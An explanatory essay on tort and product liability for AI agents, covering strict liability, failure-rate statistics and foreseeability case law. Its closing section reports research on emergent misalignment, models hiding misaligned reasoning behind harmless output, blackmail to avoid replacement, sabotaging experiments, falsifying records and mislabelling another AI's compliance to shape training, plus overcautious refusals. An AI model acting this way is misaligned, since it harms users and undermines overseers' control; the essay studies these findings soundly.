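If courts applied the one-bite rule to AI agents, they would have to decide which earlier failures count as a warning to a deployer. A failure in one copy of a model is a warning about every other copy, so courts might excuse only the first failure of each model, rather than the first failure each deployer experiences.

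The words "unusual for its kind" create a further problem. Bulls are often aggressive, so under the traditional rule an owner who knows only that his bull has a normal temper for a bull is not strictly liable. Similarly, if all agents occasionally delete things they should not, a deployer could argue that its agent was no worse than the rest. Knowing that agents in general are unreliable would then count for less than knowing that one of them was unusually bad. A court could avoid this result by treating agents like tigers, but it would first have to find that agents are dangerous as a class.

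A forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, compares AI to farm animals instead. It proposes that whoever deploys a model should pay for the harm it does, even if the model is open-source. The traditional common law made a farmer pay when his cattle strayed and ate a neighbour's crops, whether or not he knew they were likely to escape. The comparison works well for agents that escape the systems they were supposed to stay in, but poorly for the hospital's agent, which did its damage while doing its assigned work.

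### The European product liability directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof that they were careless. It expressly covers software, and DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that the preamble treats AI developers as manufacturers. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026, and a 1985 directive continues to cover earlier products.

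Under the new EU Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider its foreseeable uses and the effect of any ability to keep learning after its release. Latham & Watkins' *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024) explains that a manufacturer may therefore be liable when a product that learns develops unexpected harmful behavior. Izquierdo Grau (2026) would apply the learning factor to generative AI, but not to systems whose behavior stays the same after deployment.

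The heart patient's family would find this easier than a negligence claim in one important respect. If they show that the death resulted from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, the court must presume that the agent was defective. It must also presume a defect if they show that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can then try to rebut either presumption.

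The state-of-knowledge defence, also called the development-risk defence, reintroduces foreseeability. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This resembles the excuse for a first failure but is much harder to establish, because the manufacturer's own ignorance does not help it if someone else could have found the flaw. If the manufacturer still controls the software, for instance because it can send out updates, the relevant period also continues after release. If researchers learn in March how to detect a flaw, a manufacturer that still controls the agent may be unable to use the defence for an accident in September.

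Here too, people would argue about how to describe the failure, because testers could have discovered "a tendency to rank patients wrongly" but perhaps not an obscure interaction between the model and one hospital's data.

Member states may keep existing national rules that exclude the defence if they notify the European Commission by December 9, 2026. They may also introduce new exclusions for specific categories of products, if these are proportionate and serve the public interest. Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence altogether, and Spain excluded it for food and medicines. A country that excluded it for medical AI would make manufacturers liable even for defects that nobody could have found.

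A hospital that buys an agent and uses it as supplied is not a manufacturer, so the directive does not make it liable. It can become one in several ways:

- It develops an agent for its own use.
- It puts its own name or trademark on somebody else's agent and so presents itself as the manufacturer.
- It substantially modifies an agent outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service.

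Unless product-safety rules set another threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk. If a hospital retrained a general office agent to rank surgical patients, the modification could easily meet this definition. Choosing among settings the developer offers probably would not. The legal scholar Marija Ampovska regards this shift from user to manufacturer as an overlooked danger for hospitals and doctors who use AI.

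The directive compensates only natural persons, for death, injury and damage to property or data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. Neither PocketOS, which lost a business database, nor Hugging Face, which is a company, could claim under it.

American product liability is less strict than its reputation suggests. It imposes liability without fault for manufacturing defects, such as a faulty sensor. But Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, explains that most AI errors come from training and so count as design defects. For these, courts usually ask whether the maker could reasonably have made the product safer, which is nearly the same test as negligence. Herbosch suggests treating poor training data like a manufacturing defect, which would make the developer strictly liable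 for the resulting errors.

### How carefully and how much

The economist Shavell, whom Lior also cites, gives another reason for strict liability that does not depend on fairness. Negligence controls how carefully people do something, whereas strict liability also controls how much of it they do.

Suppose an agent runs the machines at night in a factory next to a public road. Without a supervisor, there is a one-in-25,000 chance each night of an accident that does $10 million of harm to passers-by, so the expected harm is $400 a night. A supervisor costs $100 a night and halves the chance. It would be negligent not to hire one, because $100 of care prevents $200 of expected harm. The factory fills its most profitable orders first, so each extra night it runs in a week earns less.

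| Night | Profit after paying the supervisor | Expected harm to passers-by |
|---|---|---|
| First | $900 | $200 |
| Second | $500 | $200 |
| Third | $250 | $200 |
| Fourth | $150 | $200 |
| Fifth | $50 | $200 |

Under negligence, the factory hires the supervisor and then owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. Every night makes a profit, so it runs all five. Under strict liability, it still hires the supervisor but must also pay for the remaining accidents, so it stops after the third night. The fourth and fifth nights together would earn $200 and cause $400 of expected harm.

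A court could in theory reach the same result under negligence law by deciding that the fourth night was unreasonable. The Tennessee judges in *McCall* did something similar when they weighed the usefulness of a journey against the danger of a seizure. But a court would need to know what each night was worth to the factory, whereas under strict liability the factory can do the calculation itself.

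The factory needs a rough idea of the average cost of accidents, but it does not need to foresee any particular one. A danger that nobody has imagined will not affect its decision until the first claims arrive. Shavell's argument is therefore strongest for failures that recur in new forms. It is weakest for the first failure of its kind, where the case for making the deployer pay depends mostly on fairness. Friendly also relied on fairness in *Bushey*, because he doubted that making the government pay would prevent many accidents.

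### Objections and replies

One objection to strict liability, based on Friendly's doubts, is that the victim may be better placed to prevent the harm or insure against it. Friendly thought that leaving the loss with the drydock's owner might have led it to put locks on the valves, as most modern drydocks had. A software company that expects strangers' agents to probe its systems is in a similar position, but a patient is not. Lior argues that people generally cannot protect themselves against someone else's AI system. Strict liability can also take account of a victim's carelessness, as in the European directive, which lets courts reduce compensation when the injured person was partly at fault.

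Ramakrishnan raises the more serious objection that strict liability makes a firm pay for all the harm it does, even though other people receive some of the benefits. If the factory made a medicine, and the fourth night's output were worth $100 more to patients than they paid for it, the factory should run that night, but strict liability would stop it. The example of the hospital agent that filled cancelled slots was based on the same objection.

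The same pressure affects how a model behaves. A developer that must pay whenever someone misuses information about safe doses of a medicine may train its model to refuse questions about doses, even from people who need the answers. Ramakrishnan adds that liability has probably driven useful vaccines off the market, and that a general-purpose model can cause harm in so many ways that the risk is hard to insure. Herbosch similarly argues that the main benefits of early versions of products such as self-driving cars may come years later and go to people who never paid for them.

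An old reply in defence of strict liability comes from *Powell v. Fall* (1880), where an English judge said that a dangerous machine "ought to be suppressed" if it does not earn enough to pay for the damage it does. That ignores the machine's benefits to other people. Shavell and Weil's better answer is to keep strict liability and have the government subsidise activities that benefit the public. A payment of $100 for the fourth night would keep the factory running.

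Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change a developer's reasons for making its model refuse a particular request. Only a subsidy for particular capabilities would, and officials would find that very hard to design. This is a good reply for developers, whose models have thousands of uses, but a weaker one for a deployer that uses an agent for one task. A health system could reward a hospital for the patients its agent helps by paying it more for each operation it performs.

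Lior accepts that liability may discourage innovation, but argues that lowering the standard would give AI firms too little reason to improve their systems. Ramakrishnan prefers to keep negligence and make it easier to prove. An injured person could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness when a model does something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, or when it plainly fails to perform as safely as people may legitimately expect. The developer could still win by showing that it had been careful.

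Strict liability also works badly against a firm that cannot pay. If the factory has only $1 million in assets, it can lose no more than that in a $10 million accident. With a supervisor, its expected payment falls from $200 a night to $20, so it runs all five nights. It may not hire the supervisor either, since going without one saves $100 a night and raises its expected payment by only $20. Negligence fails in the same way, because the firm would risk an expected $40 a night in damages to save $100. Defenders of strict liability usually respond that such firms should have to carry insurance.

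Another response is a no-fault compensation scheme, which pays injured people from a fund without requiring them to show that anyone was careless. New Zealand has had one for accidental injuries since 1974. The United States has one for certain vaccine injuries, financed by a tax on each dose. The European directive allows member states to use or create such schemes, preferably without public money, for people who cannot get compensation because nobody is liable or the liable firm is insolvent.

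A fund suits first failures because the heart patient's family could claim even if nobody could have foreseen or explained the error. Ramakrishnan sees a case for a government scheme if AI greatly increases unemployment and inequality, but doubts that the scheme should cover only injuries caused by AI. It would be odd to compensate the heart patient's family but not the family of someone who died because a human scheduler made an equally blameless mistake.

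If the government finances the fund from general taxation, the factory has no reason to stop after the third night. A levy of $200 a night would give it the same reason to stop as strict liability does, and would work even if the firm could not pay for a $10 million accident. But a factory with a supervisor would pay the same flat levy as one without, so the government would have to vary the levy with the precautions each firm takes, or let injured people continue to sue careless firms.

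## Whether a known failure rate makes the next failure foreseeable

A deployer of AI agents may know its agent's failure rate, meaning the share of runs in which the agent misbehaves in a defined way, without being able to describe the next failure. Similarly, the operator of a factory that runs its machines at night knows roughly how often they cause an accident, but not which night the next one will happen, what will go wrong or who will be walking past. Whether the deployer can still call the next failure unforeseeable depends partly on arithmetic and partly on how the law defines foreseeability.

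### How exposure makes a rare failure likely

Suppose an agent fails in a share *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent, so that a failure in one makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that *n* runs all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an agent that fails once in a million runs, this gives:

| Number of runs | Average number of failures | Chance of at least one |
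|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |

If an agent fails about once in a million runs, a clinic that runs it 10,000 times has only a 1 percent chance of a failure, while a hospital chain that runs it three million times should expect about three. Each run is equally dangerous to the patient in both cases. A developer that supplies the agent to 300 such clinics should also expect about three failures, even though any one clinic would be surprised to have one.

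The same arithmetic applies to drivers. Anyone can have a first seizure, so a bus company with enough drivers can expect that one of them eventually will. That doesn't make the company liable for the resulting crash, just as Jordan Marcum's employer wasn't liable for hers. An injured passenger could try to show that the company itself was careless, for instance because it didn't fit a brake that stops the bus when the driver collapses, but the size of the workforce wouldn't be enough to prove that.

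### What a clean record is worth

The hospital in the first example had used its scheduling agent for eight months without a dangerous error. If the agent makes one list a day, that is about 240 lists without such an error.

A simple rule gives the highest failure rate that is reasonably consistent with such a record. If the true rate were 3/*n*, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row would be about 5 percent. Statisticians therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below about 3/*n*. For the hospital this is 3/240, or one dangerous error every 80 days. Civil courts ask only what is more likely than not, but lowering the confidence level to 50 percent still gives a bound of roughly one in 350. (A confidence level is not quite the probability that something is true, so it doesn't correspond exactly to the legal standard.)

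The agent may be far safer than that, but eight clean months are too few to prove it. If a nurse's check costs $20 a day and a death is valued at $10 million, skipping the check makes sense only when the chance of a fatal error is below one in 500,000 per day. To establish that with 95 percent confidence from a clean record alone, the hospital would need 1.5 million clean days, or more than 4,000 years. It could gather evidence faster by using simulated lists or by pooling its record with other hospitals' records.

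A driver's own record is not much better as evidence. Thirty years without a seizure is about 11,000 days, which puts her daily risk below about one in 3,700. Stronger evidence in her favor comes from doctors' knowledge, based on very large populations, of how rarely healthy adults have a first seizure. A hospital with a newly released model has no comparable population to draw on.

### New kinds of failure also have a rate

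A deployer with a long list of past failures can estimate the chance that the next one will be of a completely new kind, which weakens a claim that it could not have expected such a failure. The statistician I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, published a method in 1953 for judging how much a sample has missed. The Good–Turing estimate puts the chance of a new kind of failure at roughly the share of past failures whose kind has occurred only once.

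As a hypothetical example, suppose a hospital chain has run a scheduling agent two million times in a year and logged 200 failures, a rate of one in 10,000:

| Kind of failure | Times logged |
|---|---|
| Confused two patients with the same name | 90 |
| Booked an operating room already in use | 60 |
| Ignored a surgeon's leave | 30 |
| Four other kinds | 2 each |
| Twelve other kinds | 1 each |

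Twelve of the 200 failures were the only one of their kind, so the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is about 12/200, or 6 percent. If one failure were removed from the log at random, there would be a 12 in 200 chance that the other 199 included nothing like it. With only those 199 to learn from, the chain would have been as unprepared for the removed failure as it now is for the next one.

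Multiplying the two rates gives about six new kinds of failure per million runs. By the exposure formula, the chain has a 95 percent chance of at least one in its next 500,000 runs, or about three months' work. This figure is rough because it rests on only 12 such failures, so the true share could easily be 2 percent or 10 percent. Even at 2 percent, the chain would have a 98 percent chance of a new kind of failure within a year. The chain can't predict what the new failure will be or how much harm it will do, but it can foresee that one is likely.

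The estimated chance that the next failure will be new depends largely on how the chain sorts its failures. The estimate is 100% if the chain records every detail, because all 200 failures are then unique, and zero if it puts them all under "scheduling error", because none is. Choosing the categories raises the same question as the dispute about how to describe the kind of harm. For a negligence claim, it makes sense to sort failures by the injuries they could cause, such as a dangerous delay before surgery, and far fewer would then be new.

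As a deployer fixes the faults it knows about, a larger share of its remaining failures will be surprises. If the chain permanently cures the confusion over names, it should have about 110 failures in the next two million runs instead of 200. The expected number of failures of a new kind stays about the same, so their share rises from 6 percent to about 11 percent. A high proportion of surprises is therefore not in itself a sign of carelessness.

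### When the estimates stop working

All these formulas assume that the agent and its work stay the same. A new release of the model may have lost old faults and acquired others. Or the agent may stay the same while its job changes, as when a hospital that has tested it on routine operations starts using it for emergencies. In either case the old record is still some evidence, but *n* no longer counts runs of the system now in use. In a lawsuit, the hospital cannot rely fully on its clean record, and an injured patient who relies on last year's failures has to show that the new version is likely to share them.

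The formulas also assume that failures are independent, but agents' failures often aren't, because many copies share one model. Suppose an agent still fails once in a million runs on average, but the failures come in batches of 100 because each faulty update affects many runs. Over three million runs, the expected number of failures is still three, but the chance of at least one falls from 95 percent to about 3 percent. A large deployer could run such an agent for years without a failure and then harm a hundred people in one morning.

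Test results have the same weakness when a firm repeats the same cases. A firm that runs 100 test cases 100 times each has 10,000 results. If the outcome depends almost entirely on the case, those results provide little more information than 100 independent tests, and a perfect score supports an upper bound of about 3 percent on the failure rate, not 0.03 percent. Failures that attackers cause are not random either, because attackers look for inputs that make an agent go wrong.

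Another problem with the Good–Turing estimate is that it counts only the failures somebody noticed. If a hospital's staff spot double bookings at once but seldom notice a patient placed too low on the list, the log will undercount the most dangerous kind of failure. The estimate also cannot be calculated for an agent with no logged failures.

A deployer should treat a known failure rate as a reason to expect more failures, and be much more hesitant to treat a low rate as proof of safety. A low rate can mislead if failures are correlated or the model has changed, but neither possibility makes it reasonable to ignore failures that have already happened.

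### Knowing that someone will be hurt

The legal scholar Kenneth Simons examined a similar problem in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). The owner of a large construction project may be confident, from figures for earlier projects, that some workers will die before it is finished. The owner has statistical knowledge, because he expects deaths but does not know whose. A person who knows that a particular worker is standing beside explosives and sets them off anyway has individualized knowledge. Both are almost certain that somebody will die, yet the law treats the person with the explosives as a killer and may find no fault with the owner.

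Simons gives a qualified defence of this difference. On his account, knowingly causing harm is so blameworthy because it imposes a concentrated risk on an individual victim. The owner of the building project imposes small risks on many workers over several years, and a death becomes nearly certain only when one adds the risks together. If each risk is reasonable, a bigger project does not make the owner a deliberate wrongdoer.

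American tort law makes a similar distinction. It usually treats harm as intentional if the defendant was substantially certain it would happen. The commentary to the Restatement would limit this to cases where the defendant knew the harm would fall on a particular person, or on someone in a small group in one place. A hospital chain that expects three failures in three million runs does not intend any of them. Its position would be much worse if its engineers noticed that the agent kept dropping the same patient because of an odd character in her record, and did not fix the problem.

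None of this helps a deployer argue that a failure was unforeseeable. Simons asks when knowledge makes a defendant especially culpable, but negligence does not require knowledge. It requires only that a reasonable person would have anticipated harm of the relevant kind. The Edinburgh workmen did not know which child would pick up their lamp, and a deployer that can predict how many people its agent will hurt has, if anything, foreseen more than they did.

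The known failure rate must measure a relevant kind of failure, however. A firm may know that its agent makes a mistake in one email out of 500, but if all of those mistakes are typing errors, the rate is almost no help in predicting whether the agent will delete a customer's records. The injured person needs to connect the known failures to the harm that followed, which is easy when an agent that often puts patients in the wrong place does it again with a worse result.

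### The cricket ball and the burning oil

Even when a failure was foreseeable, the deployer may have been right to take the risk. The classic example is *Bolton v Stone*, which the House of Lords decided in 1951. In 1947, a cricket ball hit and injured Bessie Stone outside her house in Cheetham Hill, Manchester. A batsman had struck it almost 100 yards, over a fence whose top was 17 feet above the pitch. The club had played there since about 1864, decades before the road was built, and two people who had been members for more than thirty years had never seen a hit like it.

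Balls had reached the road before, though only about six times in 28 years. Stone argued that even one was a warning. The club knew that another ball could reach the road and hit someone. Lord Porter thought this was not enough. If people had to prevent every conceivable injury, nobody could safely drive a car or fly an aeroplane. In his view there had to be "sufficient probability to lead a reasonable man to anticipate it". The House of Lords found for the club.

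That wording makes it sound as if Stone's injury was too unlikely to be foreseeable. Lord Reid, who had also sat in *Bolton*, explained the result differently fifteen years later when he delivered the Privy Council's judgment in *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)*. He said that the injury had been "plainly foreseeable", but that a mathematician could have calculated that such an injury was likely only once in several thousand years, and a reasonable club could decide to do nothing about so small a risk.

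Lord Reid's explanation is easier to apply to agents because it separates the size of a risk from whether anyone could have foreseen it. Suppose the cricket club could expect to injure a passer-by once in 5,000 years. If 5,000 clubs had similar grounds, together they would injure about one person a year. A national cricket association could predict that rate quite confidently, but each club's decision to keep playing would be as reasonable as before, unless the association knew of a cheap precaution for all of them.

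In October 1951, engineers on the ship *Wagon Mound* carelessly let a large quantity of furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where welders were repairing two other vessels. The wharf's manager stopped the welding but resumed it after being advised that it was safe. Two days after the spill, the oil caught fire, probably because a drop of hot metal had landed on something floating in it.

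The wharf's owner sued and lost in 1961, in the first *Wagon Mound* case, because the trial judge had found that the ship's operator could not have been expected to know that the oil would burn on water. The owners of the two damaged vessels then sued over the same fire and won. They offered different evidence, which persuaded their trial judge that the engineers would have thought a fire possible, though only in very exceptional circumstances. The wharf's owner had a good reason not to offer such evidence, because if the engineers should have expected a fire, so should its own manager, who had let the welding continue. In New South Wales at the time, any carelessness of this kind by the injured party defeated a claim completely.

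A business that sues the developer of an agent it deployed faces a milder version of this problem. The more evidence it produces that everyone knew agents might delete databases, the more careless it looks for having connected one to its database without a separate backup. Today this would usually reduce its compensation rather than defeat its claim.

The second trial judge had still rejected the negligence claim, reasoning that such a remote risk was not reasonably foreseeable. The Privy Council disagreed, holding that a reasonable person would neglect a real risk, one they would not brush aside as far-fetched, only with "some valid reason for doing so", such as the considerable expense of removing it. The cricket club had such a reason, but the ship's engineers did not, because spilling oil was an offence, wasted money and would have been easy to stop.

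There is no failure rate below which a harm becomes unforeseeable. The case summary *Jolley v Sutton London Borough Council* reports that the House of Lords took the same view in a case about a derelict boat. The Lords held that foreseeability is not a fixed point on a scale of probability, and that the council was liable for an injury that was not particularly likely.

For a deployer, much depends on whether the risk resembles the cricket case or the oil case. Scheduling operations is useful, but an agent doing it will sometimes make mistakes. A hospital that knows the rate and takes sensible precautions may be able to defend the remaining risk as the club did. But if the agent also has permission to delete patient records, which it never needs, the hospital gains nothing from the extra danger and could remove it in a few minutes. Leaving the permission in place would then be careless even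 if the chance of disaster were one in a million. A known rate can therefore settle whether a failure was foreseeable, but whether the deployer was negligent also depends on how burdensome the precautions would have been.

*Bolton* may protect defendants less than it seems to. *Six and out?*, an article written fifty years after the decision, points out that the club, unusually, had no liability insurance, and that the importance of cricket influenced the judges. The judges also stressed that the facts were unusual, which left room for a different result against an insured defendant. A company selling an AI service would probably get less sympathy than an amateur sports club.

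The principle has lasted, though. In *Lewis v Wandsworth*, a trial judge decided that the council should have warned people on a path in a London park that a cricket match was going on beside it. The council appealed, arguing in part that the judge had been wrong to distinguish *Bolton*, according to an extract from the judgment published by The National Archives. The High Court held in 2020 that no warning was necessary. *Liability for Accident in Public Park* (Goudie, 2020) summarises the case as holding that a reasonably foreseeable accident is not enough for liability, and that the court must also consider how serious the accident might be, how likely it was, and what could have been done about it.

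### Errors as a calculable engineering risk

Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, argue that a known failure rate understates what people can foresee, because the causes of AI errors can themselves be calculated. They apply this argument to lawyers who file briefs that cite invented cases. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger's lawyers relied on six court opinions that ChatGPT had made up. Lawyers in such cases have often said they did not know that an AI system could invent a case.

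Restrepo and colleagues built a very simple model of attention, the operation by which a language model weighs each earlier piece of text when choosing the next one. Their model has only one attention unit, called a head, while real systems have many heads in many layers. It represents four types of content as lists of numbers: neutral facts, sound legal reasoning, difficult legal questions and fabrications. At every step it chooses the type that best matches a weighted average of everything so far. Given a prompt that mixes facts with a difficult question, it produces two pieces of neutral fact and six of sound reasoning, then a fabrication. They conclude that invented citations are a foreseeable engineering risk rather than a random glitch.

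The calculation only weakly supports that conclusion, because the chosen numbers guarantee the result. Fabrications score 0.9 on the dimension that represents sound reasoning, while sound reasoning scores only 0.8. Once the model has produced enough sound reasoning, a fabrication will always be the better match, even if the prompt contained no difficult question. The exercise shows how a system could switch abruptly from good output to bad, but a lawyer could not use it to predict when a real system will do so.

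A calculable cause is neither necessary nor sufficient for a failure to be foreseeable. A seizure caused by a tumour follows physical laws, but a driver who has one is excused if she had no way of knowing about the tumour. Everyone knows that a die thrown repeatedly will soon come up six, even though nobody can predict which throw it will be. Lawyers should expect fabricated citations because such citations have been widely reported and professional bodies have warned about them since 2024. Restrepo and colleagues accept that courts don't need their theory to punish unverified filings.

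Their practical advice is sounder. In their example, the fabrication comes after a long stretch of accurate text, just when the lawyer has begun to trust the tool. If real systems behave at all like this, a lawyer who checks only the opening pages of a brief learns little about the rest, because those pages are not a random sample. Likewise, an agent's success on the early steps of a long task would be little evidence of how it will do on the later ones.

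### Warnings from the system itself

A system's own logs may be better evidence of what a particular firm could foresee. Many AI systems log risk scores and policy warnings as they run, and *Operational Agency* proposes letting injured people rely on these records, as courts already let them rely on a manufacturer's internal safety studies. It also proposes using the logs to supply the probability and size of the loss in Learned Hand's formula, both of which are usually guesswork.

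A court can put a system's risk scores into a formula as probabilities only if the scores are accurate. If the system gives 1,000 actions a 2 percent chance of causing harm, about 20 of them should turn out to be harmful. Otherwise the scores are only a warning of some kind.

Suppose an agent flags 30,000 of its three million runs as risky, and three of the flagged runs cause harm. The deployer clearly had notice, but only one warning in 10,000 preceded harm. Reviewing every flagged run at $5 each would cost $150,000. If each failure costs a customer $10,000, the reviews would prevent only $30,000 of harm, so it would be reasonable to skip them. Ignoring the warnings is very hard to defend if each failure kills a patient. Here too, the logs can be enough to prove that the harm was foreseeable, but not to settle whether the deployer was careless.

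*Operational Agency* also suggests that a developer should be answerable for risks described in its model's training data, which the paper calls "embedded knowledge". This goes too far if it means any risk mentioned there. A large model's training data describes nearly every danger people have written about, so the developer would have notice of almost everything. A warning the system gave about the task at hand is much better evidence of notice than a paragraph somewhere in billions of pages.

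If logs can be used as evidence, deployers may stop recording risk scores so that they have nothing to hand over in a lawsuit. *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), which the article cites, offers an answer. The case concerned tugboats without working radios to receive storm warnings. Judge Learned Hand held that the owners were not excused by the fact that few others in the trade had installed radios, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. On that reasoning, a firm that switches off an inexpensive warning system would be answerable for what it would have learned from the system.

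## How well experts and tests have predicted new agent behaviour

A firm's logs cover only the dangers somebody thought to record. A deployer that calls a failure the first of its kind anywhere is making the larger claim that nobody had reason to expect it. Researchers have gathered evidence on such claims by asking experts to judge results they had not seen and by comparing forecasts with what models later did.

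According to an Anthropic memo on research from 2022, developers could predict that a model's overall performance would improve steadily as they added data and computing power, but they "can't tell you precisely what new behaviors will emerge". The best-known example of a behavior that nobody predicted came three years later.

### A result that surprised researchers

In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further on a small set of examples) using code with security holes. The model learned to write insecure code without warning the user, but it also began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. Some of its answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave malicious advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

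The researchers found emergent misalignment by chance. In *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, one of them describes asking a model left over from an earlier project how aligned it was with human values. It gave itself a much lower rating than the original model gave itself. A colleague suggested asking for a napalm recipe, which the model refused to provide. Eventually, a question about humans and AIs produced a clearly misaligned answer.

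*On Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary on the work, quotes Evans's account of a survey the team ran before publishing. Researchers who did not know the results read a long list of possible findings that included the real ones, and judged how surprising each would be. They found the real ones highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

This is unusually good evidence about foreseeability because hindsight could not influence the respondents. But Evans's summary gives no figures, and the ratings would mean less if the respondents had also found most of the invented results surprising.

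After the paper came out, many people online said the result was obvious. According to the commentary, most of them were misremembering what they had thought before. One man had in fact predicted the general problem, that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways. He had not foreseen the form it took, and he said he was still surprised.

### Explanations that came later

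Other teams soon produced the same effect with different training data. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that researchers at Imperial College London used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, and got higher rates of misalignment than with insecure code.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a study in which, unlike in those experiments, nobody chose the bad examples on purpose. The model learned to cheat on real coding tasks that a developer used for training, and broader misalignment followed. Ordinary safety training, based on chats, then made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. In 40 to 80 percent of the misaligned responses, the reasoning was misaligned but the final output looked harmless, so a deployer that checked only the output would have missed the misalignment.

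*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, proposes that fine-tuning a model on bad code makes it misaligned by strengthening internal features that correspond to a "misaligned persona". An early guess, that the fine-tuning reversed the model's safety training, is probably wrong. The paper tested it on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and that version became about as misaligned as the normal one.

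Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, also reject that explanation. They argue that training affects a model's answers most when requests resemble the training examples. They took 822 prompts that people had sent to chatbots and measured how closely the original model's internal representation of each one matched the harmful training data. After the harmful training, answers tended to be more harmful the closer the prompt was to that data. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

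That figure overstates how predictable the effect was. It compares averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at whichever layer of the model gave the best fit, so the measure would predict a single answer less well. Li and colleagues also discovered the pattern by studying models that had already become misaligned. Their measure shows where misalignment is likely to appear, but not whether a given dataset will cause it.

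Harmful content in the training data isn't a reliable sign that a model will become misaligned either. *Position* (2026), a critique of research in this area, reports fine-tuning a model on unusual aesthetic preferences, with nothing malicious in the examples. Of the 918 coherent answers the model then gave to a standard set of questions, 54 (5.9 percent) were misaligned. Another team had found a misalignment rate of about 4 percent after training a model on insecure code.

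### Forecasting misalignment from training data

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict before training whether fine-tuning would make models misbehave more. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 types of misbehavior, such as deception and flattery. For each combination of model, dataset and type of misbehavior, a forecaster estimated the chance of a noticeable increase.

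Leading AI models did badly when the researchers simply asked them for a forecast. Given one case in which misbehavior had increased and one in which it had not, they ranked the two correctly 48 to 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Models asked to forecast their own behavior were right 45 percent of the time. Asking a model what might go wrong takes little effort, but its reassurance about how further training will change it seems to be weak evidence.

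A more elaborate method got the order right 80 percent of the time. An AI system read the dataset and scored how strongly and how broadly the data pushed a model towards misbehavior. A simple statistical formula combined those scores with how often each type of misbehavior had appeared in other experiments and how the model behaved before training. The formula gave the most weight to breadth, so it already incorporated the finding that surprised researchers in 2025, that narrow training can have broad effects.

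A developer that fine-tuned a model on insecure code in 2024 could credibly say that nobody expected the training to make the model broadly malicious, but that claim would no longer be credible in 2026, even from a developer that had no idea what its model would do.

This kind of forecasting is still crude. When cases with and without an increase were equally common, the best method was wrong about 30 percent of the time. It predicts answers to multiple-choice questions after training on only 1,000 examples, and it is limited to types of misbehavior that researchers have already named. Chen and colleagues leave unknown types to future work.

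### Tests designed to provoke misbehavior

Other researchers try to provoke misbehavior in simulations before it happens in practice. *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives* describes a 2025 experiment in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in a fictitious company. Each model had a business goal, access to sensitive information and the ability to send email. It then learned of a threat to itself, such as an engineer's plan to replace it. The scenario discouraged it from raising the problem with colleagues and gave it a chance to protect itself by misbehaving.

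Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in about 96 percent of test runs, according to Fortune (2025). The rate was 80 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 percent for DeepSeek-R1. The Decoder reports that these figures come from a text-only version of the test and the researchers had tailored the scenarios to Anthropic's models.

The test showed that leading models were capable of coercing people who stood in their way. These rates don't measure how often they would do so in ordinary work, because the researchers built a situation in which blackmail was the obvious way out. If a situation like that arises once in ten million runs, a 96 percent rate adds about one case of blackmail per ten million runs.

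Later results show how hard such tests are to interpret. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test. But Anthropic declined to report full results for the scenarios in the document it published with Haiku 4.5 (quoted by the developer Simon Willison). The model had often said that it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust that it would behave the same way in a real emergency.

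Anthropic also found that training a model on prompts very similar to the test could lower its blackmail rate without improving its behavior in a broader audit. A deployer that reads about a blackmail rate of zero therefore learns that the developer knew about the problem and worked on it, but not that the problem is gone. Anthropic accepts that its audits cannot yet rule out catastrophic actions.

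The follow-up, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, found new forms of misbehavior in newer models. They ran each scenario 20 times per model, with these results among others:

| Scenario | Misbehavior | Results |
|---|---|---|
| An AI laboratory plans an experiment that the agent has objected to | Secretly sabotaging the experiment | Gemini 3.1 Pro in 11 of 20 runs, Kimi K2.6 in 1 of 20, ten other models never |
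| A founder wants to hide a payment to himself from investors | Altering company records | DeepSeek V4 in 20 of 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 of 20, Claude Opus 4.8 in 1 of 20, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never |

In a third experiment, models had to label whether another AI system had followed its instructions. The other system had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt included a warning that this label would be used to train future models not to refuse, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74 percent of the time. When the warning applied to the other label instead, the error rate fell to 3 percent.

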